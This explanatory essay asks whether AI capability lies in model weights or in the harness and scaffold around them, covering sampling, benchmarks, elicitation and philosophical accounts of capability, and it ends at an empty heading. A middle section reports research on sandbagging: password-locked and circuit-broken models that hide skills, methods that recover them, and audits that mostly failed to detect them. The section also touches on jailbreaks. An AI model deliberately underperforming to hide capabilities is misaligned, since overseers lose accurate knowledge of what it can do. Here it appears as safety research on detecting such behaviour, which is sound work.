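# Does AI capability belong to the model weights or to the whole system around them?

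## Weights, scaffolds and the question between them

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers called weights and a fixed recipe, called the architecture, for calculating with them. The developer trains the model with a program that runs this calculation over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The adjustments stop when training ends. A model is called frozen if its weights stay the same throughout a comparison.

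Such a model is a list of numbers, and it needs ordinary software to do the things people credit it with, such as passing a bar exam, repairing code or proving a theorem. That software turns the exam paper into something the weights can process, picks words out of what they compute, and may also run searches or keep notes. All of this surrounding apparatus is the scaffold. The harness is the software part of the scaffold, which calls the model repeatedly, passes it information and carries out its actions, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. The weights and one particular scaffold together make up a system. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether an ability belongs to the weights or to the system, and the disagreement begins with how narrow a job the weights do.

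### What the weights compute

Text reaches the weights as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives *un*, *believ* and *able* as examples. The developer chooses the full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training the model. It can contain on the order of 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

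Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, write the core of a language model as a function $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It takes a finite list of tokens and returns one number, a score, for every token in the vocabulary $V$:

$$p_\theta : (x_1, \dots, x_n) \longmapsto \mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

Given the tokens of "The capital of Germany is", a well-trained model returns a high score for "Berlin", a lower one for "Munich", a very low one for "spoon", and a score for each of the other hundred thousand or so candidates. It outputs only these scores, not a sentence or a decision, and nothing carries over to the next calculation unless it is included in the next input. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, calls this the "bare-bones" model and writes that "it doesn't do anything until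 it is embedded in a larger system".

### What a plain chat answer already needs

Even the simplest chatbot therefore adds two things. A tokenizer translates the user's text into tokens and the chosen tokens back into text. A sampling procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The usual conversion is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three candidates, that "Berlin" scores 5, "Munich" 3 and "a" 2. At $T=1$ the chatbot picks "Berlin" 84% of the time; at $T=0.5$ it does so 98% of the time, and at $T=2$ only 63%. The weights are identical in all three cases. The software then appends the chosen token to the list and runs the weights again on the longer list, so an answer of 300 words takes several hundred runs. Shanahan describes this as an inner loop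 that builds the reply, inside an outer loop that alternates between the user's turns and the chatbot's.

The procedure for choosing tokens can greatly affect the quality of a model's text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. When they used a procedure that searches for the most probable continuation overall, GPT-2 kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. When they drew tokens straight from the computed probabilities, it produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They proposed drawing only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, which excludes the many unlikely ones. Human judges rated the resulting text well.

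Karan and Du (2025) went further in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which covers mathematics, coding and science questions. Their procedure writes an answer, jumps back to a random point in it, rewrites everything from there, and then chooses between the old and new versions by a rule that favours whichever the weights make more probable. On a mathematics test, this brought small models close to the scores of versions trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and on a coding test it brought them above those scores, all without further training. It needs many more runs of the weights per answer. Karan and Du conclude that existing models are "much more capable at single-shot reasoning than current sampling methods reveal". The word "reveal" implies that the ability was there before they wrote the procedure, which is one side of the dispute.

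### The scale of scaffolds

Builders can add a little or a lot to that minimum. The simplest addition is the prompt, the text that the software feeds to the weights. Someone who types "write to my landlord about the boiler" gets a weaker letter than someone who adds the dates, the relevant lease clause and the tone they want. Companies also insert their own text before the user's first message, which the user may never see.

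The next factor is room to reason. Each run of the weights produces one token, so a model that has to begin its reply with the final figure can do very little calculation first. If it can write out its working before answering, later runs can use each line as input. Chat apps offer this as a "thinking" or effort setting, which a person might turn up to split a restaurant bill with two discounts and a voucher.

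A user can also ask for several attempts and choose among them, for example by requesting ten names for a bakery and picking one. Software can do the choosing too. *Power-SMC* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, includes a comparison that draws 64 answers and keeps the one the model rates most probable. The gain depends heavily on whether every attempt must succeed or only one. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a system that succeeds on 75% of its attempts, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeds is about 98%, but that helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded.

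Training can't put this morning's train delays into a model's weights, so chat apps include tools such as web search. In Liu's description, the model writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and a query. The harness recognises the format, runs the search and appends the result to the token list, and the model continues from there. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also relies on tools. Without them, Claude "can only respond with text", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

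Memory works in a similar way. When an app suggests vegetarian recipes in June because the user mentioned a diet in March, it has usually saved a note and pasted it into the model's input, without changing the weights. Claude Code, for instance, loads up to 200 lines of its saved notes at the start of each session. When a conversation grows longer than the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

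A control loop lets the model keep working after its first reply. When a programmer types "fix the failing tests", the assistant runs the tests, reads the errors, finds the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Much of the outcome then depends on engineering choices outside the weights. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a comparison of models in different harnesses, lists the main ones: how the harness presents tools, what it keeps in the model's input, how it reports errors, and when it retries or stops. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka says this is partly why coding assistants can feel much more capable than the same models in a plain chat window.

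At the far end, the scaffold contains other models. A "deep research" feature in a chat app may send several copies of a model to read different sources while another copy merges the findings. Liu describes a more specialised system, Rethlas, which is one of several for research mathematics that Liu presents as "our agents". In Rethlas, one model instance writes a proof and a second, which sees only the finished draft, referees it. They repeat this until the referee finds no errors or gaps. On one open question in algebra, GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas reached a correct proof in 44 minutes, while GPT-5.5 Pro "alone" gave a wrong one. The builders chose which problems to show, so this result is weak evidence of how often Rethlas helps. Liu also uses "alone" to mean the model's web interface at its strongest setting, which includes search, code execution and memory, so both sides had a scaffold, as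 in most practical comparisons.

### What a benchmark score is a score of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, each task is a reported bug in a Python program, and a solution succeeds if the program then passes its tests. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, and leaderboards tend to list it next to a model's name.

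Strictly, though, the score belongs to a system under particular conditions. Anthropic's testing guide describes a test of an agent (a model that acts through tools) as a test of "the harness and the model working together". Changing the harness, or scaffold, can make a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks.

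There is still a case for reading a score as a fact about the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks and found that the range of scores across models was about five times as wide as the range across harnesses. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, where one would expect the harness to matter more. But *Finding the Right Fit* reports that a harness can suit one model and hamper another, and an average over many pairings can hide this.

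A score also measures only performance, which is what testers observed in one test under particular conditions, whereas capability is what a model or system can reliably do. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference with Kevin, who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries but misjudges some when he is distracted or the room is dark. We wouldn't conclude from those mistakes that he has lost the skill.

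### January and June

Suppose a laboratory tests a frozen model in January on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and the model solves 20. In June, testers run the same weights on the same tasks with a better harness, and the model solves 60. Real cases come close to this. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness, with the model held fixed, scored 19.1% through a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% through a full one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a jump from 13.3% to 38.3% on a set of puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this later model scored 62.7% on the same benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

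The disagreement in the invented case is over whether the sentence "this model can solve 60 of these tasks" would have been true in January. Everyone accepts the measurements. The weights would have returned the same scores for the same list of tokens in either month, but the June harness sent them different lists and did different things with the results. If the sentence was already true in January, though nobody knew it, the June harness was a successful piece of elicitation, the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do. If it was false, something new came into being in June.

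The way engineers ordinarily talk doesn't settle whether capability belongs to the model or the whole system. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that the gap between what models can do and what people see them do is mostly due to harnesses, which implies that the model already had the 60 in January. He also writes that a decent model with a great harness beats a great model with a bad one, which clearly attributes the better performance to the combination of model and harness.

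The answer changes how steady AI progress looks. If the 60 belonged to the weights all along, June showed only that a chart of model scores was too low, and every other point on the chart may be too low as well. If the harness created the ability, AI capability rose sharply in a month when no laboratory released a new model, and a forecaster who watches only model releases will miss such gains. Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, and a guide to what a deployed agent will do. They think only the last reading is well defined.

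The question matters more in safety testing. Suppose the 100 tasks are steps in breaking into a company's network, and the developer releases any model that scores below 50. The model passes in January and is released. Someone who credits the weights will say the test was wrong about the model, while someone who credits the system will say it was right about the January system but didn't measure June's. On either view, the released model took part in 60 successes five months later, and a January test can clear the model for June only if it somehow allows for harnesses that nobody has written yet.

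Rules can likewise apply to either the weights or the whole system. A rule about weights binds the company that trained them, and an inspector could apply it once, before release. A rule about systems also gives some responsibility to whoever wrote the June harness, which may be a different company or a student who has never trained a model.

There are three competing views of the case. On the weights view, capability belongs to the frozen weights, and scaffolds reveal it. On the system view, capability belongs to the weights and the scaffold together, and a new scaffold can create it. On the relative view, a claim about capability is complete only when it specifies the class of scaffolds and the budget allowed.

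## The case for the weights

To say what a model can do, we first have to decide what counts as part of the model. For Harding and Sharadin, a language model is only the core function $p_\theta$, and the tokenizer, the sampling procedure, the prompt and nearly all other scaffolding are background conditions of the test. Their main reason is that testers constantly change these things and still talk about the same model, much as people say that GPT-4 can pass the bar exam without specifying which chips it ran on.

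It seems odd to count the tokenizer as part of a model's surroundings, because developers train the model with one particular tokenizer. But researchers sometimes swap it, and Harding and Sharadin cite work in which a different tokenization significantly improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles. They admit that the boundary between a model and its surroundings is largely a convention, which we should judge by how useful it is for testing, and they make an exception for especially complex scaffolding. A convention can't prove that the weights have the ability, so the weights view also needs an account of what an ability is.

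### Competence and performance

Kevin's skill with Ming vases is "in his head", as Harding and Sharadin put it, so he still has it in a dark room. Linguists call this kind of underlying ability competence, as distinct from performance.

Harding and Sharadin think the same distinction explains why a language model's scores vary so much. Testers get better results by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, by asking for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), or by sampling differently. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, makes the model answer requests it normally refuses. None of these changes alters the weights, so on this view it is natural to say that they improve the conditions for using a capability the model already had.

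Jailbreaks fit this description best. Suppose a model declines to write an insulting letter, then writes a fluent one after the user adds a paragraph of role-play. The role-play doesn't teach the model to write letters, so it could presumably write them already. Chain-of-thought prompting fits less neatly, because it also lets the model run its weights many more times to work out an answer. Still, Harding and Sharadin's background conditions for Kevin include how long he may look at each vase and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. Time to reason could be a similar condition.

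### Two definitions of "can"

Harding and Sharadin begin with the definition that they think engineers already use. A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. The word "reliably" excludes a program that picks every token at random, which will produce any correct answer sooner or later. In symbols, with $B$ for a set of background conditions, it says roughly:

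$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \exists B:\; P(\text{success at } X \mid M, B) \text{ is high}$$

This gives the weights view an answer to the January and June case. A claim that suitable conditions exist isn't tied to a date. If the June harness counts as one set of background conditions, then there were conditions under which the model would solve 60 of the 100 tasks, so "this model can solve 60" was true in January. The harness didn't exist in January, so "exist" has to cover conditions that nobody has yet set up. We sometimes talk this way, as when we say that a lock has a combination that opens it even if everyone has forgotten the number.

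However, the ordinary definition includes successes that look like accidents. Kevin might have memorised the label of every vase in the test. Or he might be sorting the vases by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin describe similar cases in language models. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its score fell when researchers wrote examples where the shortcuts failed. GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

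So they add a condition. On their definition, a model can do X if there are background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. Roughly:

$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \exists B:\; P(\text{success at } X \mid \text{output directed at } X, M, B) \text{ is high}$$

For short, they say that the model "tries" to do X. They mean only that its output is easier to predict if we assume it is doing X than if we assume it is doing something else, not that it has intentions.

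### The test on 23 + 34

One proposed test of whether a model is trying to do X needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The output should change when a tester changes something in the input that matters to X, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

Suppose a tester asks a model "What is 23 + 34?" and it answers 57. If the tester changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding should answer 58. If the tester instead asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", the answer should still be 57.

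Now suppose the prompt begins by telling the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The model again answers 57, which is correct, but it still answers 57 when the tester changes 23 to 24, so it was following the instruction and wasn't adding. If the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may also answer 57 by luck. A harmless change, such as writing "plus" for the plus sign, can reveal this by producing a different number. Harding and Sharadin apply the same reasoning to prompts that contain the answer.

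An output can pass this test and still be wrong. For example, a model that answers 56 to both versions of the original question, and 57 when 23 is changed to 24, is adding, but inaccurately.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It can't separate two abilities that would always lead to the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, every change to the wording is relevant, so the tester has no irrelevant change to try. Behaviour alone may also not settle which explanation is best, so researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation.

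### The protocol

Their procedure for evaluating a model follows from the definition:

1. Decide what will count as doing X, and write many questions that call for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling methods.
3. Under each set, run every question through the model.
4. Discard the outputs that fail a test for trying, which the testers must fix in advance.
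5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do X. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

The fourth step can change the score a lot. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 addition questions. It answers 600 with a number, 570 of them correctly, and responds to the other 400 with the same remark about using a calculator. Its ordinary score would be 57%. Under this protocol, the tester discards those 400 responses because the remark doesn't vary with the numbers being added, so the score becomes 95%.

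This standard could credit a model with too much. A model that tried once and succeeded would have a perfect record, so Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They see a harder problem in safety training so effective that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. We would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They compare the model to a dancer who gets so nervous when she tries to dance that she only flails about. They suggest requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead it to do X. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability it assigns to the relevant outputs.

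The account makes sense of several common techniques. Worked examples in a prompt help the model to try the right task. Chain-of-thought prompting, they say, makes the model more likely to succeed when it tries a task, but doesn't affect whether it tries. Safety training that uses human ratings mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful tasks, without changing its chance of success when it does try. They recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, and criticise the common practice of giving every model the same prompts.

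Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, changes the weights, so by their definition it produces a different model. But they accept it as indirect evidence about the original. If a model can succeed at X after a tiny amount of extra training, compared with the original amount, the original weights probably had most of what X requires. They suggest using the amount of computing needed as a measure of how hard the ability was to elicit.

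### Skills hidden on purpose

Researchers normally know what a model can do only through tests, so they can't tell how much a test has missed. They get round this by hiding a skill in a model themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion weights learned to write code like a model with about 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password.

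The effect of the password supports the weights view. The password is a meaningless string that contains no information about programming, yet the same weights score low without it and high with it. Anyone who tested the model without the password would underestimate what the model can do, which is a mistake about the model and not just about which prompt to use.

Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the skills without the password. On tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training seems to have unlocked a skill the model already had. Recovering performance on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Training on problems from one subject usually unlocked the other subjects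 too, even when each had its own password.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It needs only a way to check answers, not demonstrations, but the locked model must produce some good answers by chance before training can reward them. When the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, it rarely produced good answers, and much of its skill stayed hidden. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that combining reinforcement learning with demonstrations can reliably recover hidden performance, even when the supervisor can't fully check the answers.

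The latest experiments recover more, with less training or none. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked scores each method closed in eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) Fine-tuning closed 90% to 103% of the gap, where a figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. Their own method closed 94% to 101% without changing any weights. As the model runs, it sets a few of the model's internal signals to the values they have when the password is present.

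Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the right signals. Signals found with grade-school science questions also unlocked withheld answers on a test of hazardous biology, so the lock seems to withhold answers through the same mechanism whatever the subject.

A model can also underperform because of its prompt. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 400 exam questions under an honest prompt and under one that rewarded wrong answers. They then switched off a small share of each model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, choosing the heads whose links with related heads had weakened most. This recovered more of the suppressed score than switching off randomly chosen heads did, although the gain varied by model. Accuracy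 under the honest prompt fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

How well a method recovers a hidden skill depends on how the skill was hidden. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to the weights often raises the scores of underperforming models. But Le and colleagues found that noise closed at most 3% of the gap on the eleven password-locked models.

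They also built a tougher lock with circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles the model's internal signals whenever the password is missing. None of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, closed more than 19% of the gap. With the password, the model still scored within four percentage points of its original level, so the skill was there all along. On a similar model from another research group, their method seemed to close 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they had it write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the real figure was 35%.

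In all these experiments the researchers knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could detect hidden skills without knowing which models had them. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two with hidden skills and three without, and gave some of them distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team had to identify the models with hidden skills. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal signals, it had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

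Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had no hidden skills. A rise in scores after a little training is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden skill than the password experiments suggest. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to.

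Together, the experiments show that frozen weights can have a skill that ordinary testing misses, and that the gap between measured and actual skill can be large. They don't show that every gain from a new harness uncovers such a skill. The researchers made sure that the model had these skills before locking them, and nobody did that with the 60 tasks in June. Greenblatt and colleagues limit their claim to skills that a prompt could bring out, and they say that tools and further training can expand what a model or system can do.

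### Who holds the weights

There are also practical reasons to treat the weights as what matters. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing, data and skilled work. A scaffold may take months to write, but anyone who gets a copy can run it, and they can often connect it to a different model with modest changes. Sometimes the change is as small as the two settings OpenAI enabled for the puzzle games.

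Whoever holds the weights can also add any scaffold later, including one that nobody had thought of when the developer tested the model. They also have options that ordinary users lack. Le and colleagues point out that their unlocking method needs access to the model's internal signals, so it can be misused only on open-weight models, which anybody can download. On those, fine-tuning already works about as well. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude from their definition of a hidden skill anything that only fine-tuning can bring out, but they note that people with access to the weights could exploit that too. Even if a test through a company's website is a fair guide to what its customers can do, it may be a poor guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

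These are strong reasons to guard the weights and test them thoroughly, but weaker reasons to think the ability is in the weights. A sonata isn't in the piano just because a piano costs far more than sheet music and is much harder to copy.

### What a failed search can show

The most serious objection is that the weights view is hard to refute. On this view, a model has a capability if suitable conditions exist for bringing it out. One success proves that they exist, but repeated failures can't rule them out, because the next prompt or harness might work. Harding and Sharadin's definition covers all possible background conditions, but under the protocol the tester tries only "several" and, if none works, concludes that the model lacks the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that their own definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt that brings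 it out might be hard to find.

The circuit-broken models are a real example of this worry. Without the password, Le and colleagues would have seen many methods fail and had good reason to conclude that the skill was gone. But if such failures never count against a hidden skill, someone who holds the weights view can say "it was there all along" after any improvement and "it may still be there" after any failure, so their claim tells us very little about the model.

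One response is to define capability more narrowly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average performance over a range of prompts is well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or adjusting the model's internal signals can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training. A tester can measure average performance, but the difference between latent and absent still depends on whether some untried prompt would work, which that average doesn't show.

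A better reply is to say how hard one searched. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget, and separates those where success is practically impossible from those where it is reliable. For a single setup, the arithmetic is simple. If a model had a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would fail 300 independent attempts in a row only about 5% of the time:

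$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So after 300 failures, a tester can be fairly confident that the chance is below 1% with that prompt and that harness.

The same calculation doesn't work across different harnesses, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the harnesses that people might write. Testers can instead measure how good their search is by trying it on models with planted skills. Suppose they start with a 50% estimate that a model has some dangerous skill. If their methods find 95% of planted skills of that type, a failed search should lower the estimate to about 5%. If the methods find only 10%, as might happen with a lock like circuit-breaking, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why the locked models are useful to testers, and why it matters that planted skills resemble the ones that models might have in practice.

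Teams can then report negative results in a form that others can check. A team might report that three or four people spent 160 hours prompting the model and examining its internals, without training it, and didn't get it to do X. Another team can spend twice as long, or allow training, and prove the first team's estimate wrong. Harding and Sharadin's idea of measuring difficulty by the computing needed for fine-tuning would give such reports a common scale.

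The reply changes the weights view's claim. "This model can't do X" becomes "this model didn't do X in a search of this kind and size", which is close to what the relative view would have people say. Someone who holds the weights view can insist that there is a further fact about what the weights could do under every possible scaffold, but then no test result would count against them, however long the search.

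## The case for the whole system

Every experiment on hidden skills, including those that found none, ran the weights inside some scaffold. People who hold the system view say there is no other way to test a model, so every score measures the weights and scaffold together.

### No neutral way to run the weights

A tester who wants to measure only the weights still needs a tokenizer, a wording for each question, a way of picking tokens and a rule for when to stop. She can avoid picking tokens by reading the model's token scores directly, such as by checking which of the letters A to D scores highest on a multiple-choice question. Harding and Sharadin note that testers increasingly work this way. But she still has to word the question, and they accept that nobody can test the core function through text without some scaffolding.

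According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent's harness must supply at least a system prompt, a set of available actions, a format for showing the model its surroundings, a policy on what to keep in the model's input, and a rule for when to stop.

The tester could use the simplest version of each and give it to every model, as ARC Prize did for its puzzle games, but a simple setup isn't necessarily neutral. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. After trying other settings, OpenAI concluded in July 2026 that "evals rarely measure models in isolation". OpenAI had an interest in saying so, since the new settings raised its own model's score, but discarding a model's reasoning is still as much a choice by the tester as keeping it.

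This argument shows that every score comes from a system, but it doesn't yet show that the capability belongs to the system. We always measure a car's top speed on a particular road in particular weather, but we still think of the speed as the car's. We can do that because a headwind slows cars fairly predictably, so testers can correct for it.

The same correction would work for models if a harness added a predictable amount to every model's score. *WHALE* (2026), which describes a method for improving a model and its harness together, treats the expected score as a function $J(\theta, h)$ of the weights $\theta$ and the harness $h$. To correct for the harness, we would need to be able to split that function into two parts:

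$$J(\theta, h) = f(\theta) + g(h)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 60 in one harness and 40 in another, while model B scores 45 and 55. In the second harness A loses 20 points and B gains 10, so no single correction fits both, and neither model is simply better. Engineers report harnesses that suit one model and hamper another. But where most harnesses rank the models in the same order, as they often do when the models differ a lot, it is reasonable to credit the weights with the difference. The strength of the case for the whole system therefore depends on how much a harness's effect varies from model to model, which people can measure.

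### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin generalize their reason for leaving out the tokenizer. They argue that it makes sense to treat a piece of scaffolding as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed across all evaluations. They add that especially complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many model calls together, seems to amount to "creating a new model".

This is a large concession from philosophers whose definition of capability otherwise favours the weights. If the June harness was complex enough, it made a new model, and the old model could not solve 60 of these tasks in January.

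The rule has odd results, though. Harding and Sharadin discuss an imaginary content filter that catches every harmful reply before the user sees it. They say that the model and filter together can't produce hate speech, but that the model itself keeps its general ability to do so. Similarly, someone who can break vases doesn't lose that general ability when one vase is wrapped in thick bubble wrap. The filtered model lacks a "deployment-specific" ability, the ability to produce hate speech in the setting where people use it.

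Suppose every tester always leaves the filter on. By the rule, the filter is part of the model, so the model can't produce hate speech. If one tester then switches the filter off, the filter becomes part of the surroundings and the model can produce hate speech, even though nobody has changed the weights or the filter.

Two people testing the same product can also draw the boundary between model and system in different places. Companies often add prompts and filters that users can't see or change. An outside researcher therefore has to treat these as part of the model, while the company's engineers can change them.

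This would not trouble Harding and Sharadin, who see the boundary as largely a convention. But the rule weakens the simplest form of the weights view, which treats the edge of the model as a plain fact about the world. The concession about complex scaffolding needs a separate argument, because scaffolding can be complex without being fixed. For example, a team may rewrite an elaborate harness every day but never change its simple rule for stopping.

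### Systems as the thing to build

Engineers arrived at the system view for practical reasons. In a Berkeley research blog post, *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that the best AI results increasingly came from compound systems, which they defined as systems that tackle tasks with multiple interacting components, such as several model calls, a search component or outside tools. They agreed that models were continually improving, but predicted that compound systems would still be the best way to get results.

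Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, develops the idea further for agents. Gu divides an agent into six components:

- the reasoning of the base model
- the memory store
- the part that decides what goes into the model's input
- the part that sends jobs to tools or helper models
- the control loop
- the part that checks results and decides which actions to permit

Gu writes an agent's performance on a long task as a function of all six components, but gives no formula and describes the equation as a way of organising ideas. An engineer can change something in each component and get a different agent from the same base model. The base model's reasoning and the choice of input are the hardest two to separate, because a stronger model can cope with messier input and tidier input can help a weaker model. Interactions like this prevent a simple correction for the harness.

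Gu gives the example of a saved note that records which file contains the code that loads a program's data. The note is correct until a programmer moves the code. An agent that trusts the note may then call code that no longer exists, while an agent with the same weights will avoid the mistake if its harness checks notes against the current files.

Gu's evidence comes mostly from other people's work. In one result, redesigning the interface a model uses to edit code, without changing the model, substantially improved its score on SWE-bench. Gu also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 working with several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. But adding a second model meant that the weights differed too. In a related analysis, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, so much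 of the advantage may have come from using more computation.

Gu also compares how three harnesses store notes and manage the model's input: Claude Code, a personal assistant called OpenClaw, and Gu's own CheetahClaws. The comparison shows that designers solve the same problems differently, but it includes no scores, so it doesn't show that the resulting systems differ in ability.

Someone who holds the weights view could accept nearly all of this. Gu even describes the harness as the thing that "translates model capability into long-horizon agent behavior", which suggests that the capability was already in the model. Gu's firmest point against leaving out the harness is that, however good models become, an agent that acts in the world needs something around it to decide what it may do. For example, an agent with no access to a company's payroll can't pay anybody. A defender of the weights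 would say that an accountant locked out of the office still knows how to run a payroll. Both are right, since the weights view is about general ability and the system view is about ability in that setting.

### Training with the harness in place

Developers now train the weights for the harness they will run in, rather than combining the two after training. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and summarises conversations that grow too long. It uses the same arrangement in ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex. A harness that discards the reasoning therefore runs the weights in conditions that were absent from training.

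*ClawGym II* (2026) describes training agents by reward inside ready-made harnesses, and warns that a model trained in only one may come to depend on that harness's way of calling tools and managing the input. It suggests training a single model in several harnesses at once, in this case OpenClaw and Claude Code. According to *HarnessX* (2026), a model may also acquire new abilities in training that go unused because its harness never calls on them.

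Other researchers change the weights and the harness together. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Co-Harness* with two Qwen models, of about 8 and 32 billion weights, that used a Python interpreter to solve competition mathematics problems. In each round, the model first attempts problems in its current harness. A second language model then reads the failed attempts and attributes each to one of six causes. Five are faults in the harness, such as an unclear prompt or a badly described tool. The sixth is a mistake by the model itself, which this step doesn't try to fix.

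The second model proposes small edits to fix the harness faults. The program keeps an edit only if it reduces the failures it was meant to fix and doesn't lower performance on a separate set of problems. The model then tries again in the repaired harness, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that succeed. The fine-tuned model starts the next round.

They tested the results on three competitions of 30 problems each. These are the average scores across both models:

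| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Harness designed by people, original weights | 54.2% |
| Harness repaired once, original weights | 58.5% |
| One full round of repair and fine-tuning | 73.5% |
| Two full rounds | 78.9% |

Repairing the harness alone gave about four points more than the human design. The other 20 points came from rounds that changed both the harness and the weights. Chen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning the model on successful attempts from the unrepaired harness, so we can't tell how much the repairs contributed to those 20 points. Fine-tuning might have achieved most of that gain without them.

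They also worried that the model might become dependent on its harness and do worse without it, a problem they call "harness debt". They argue that the rising scores show real skill. But the model got those scores using a Python interpreter and the harness that runs it, so the scores don't show how well it would do without them.

Even so, the method shows how a useful habit can move from the harness into the weights. Suppose a harness makes the model check each answer by running a short program. After fine-tuning on enough successful attempts, the model may start checking its answers unprompted, and the engineers can delete that part of the harness. The system would solve the same problems as before, yet someone who credits only the weights might have to say that the model gained an ability.

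Developers can also choose how much the weights depend on the harness. According to *JoMoHa* (2026), alternating updates to the weights and the harness doesn't by itself guarantee that they stay compatible. If weights are trained in step with one harness, their performance there may be poor evidence of how they would perform in another. Training in a mixture of harnesses should produce skills that transfer more easily, which is closer to what the weights view assumes. *CoHARL* (2026) combines the two aims. It trains one set of weights in a pool of harnesses, but its final goal is the best score for a single pair of weights and harness.

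### Otto's notebook

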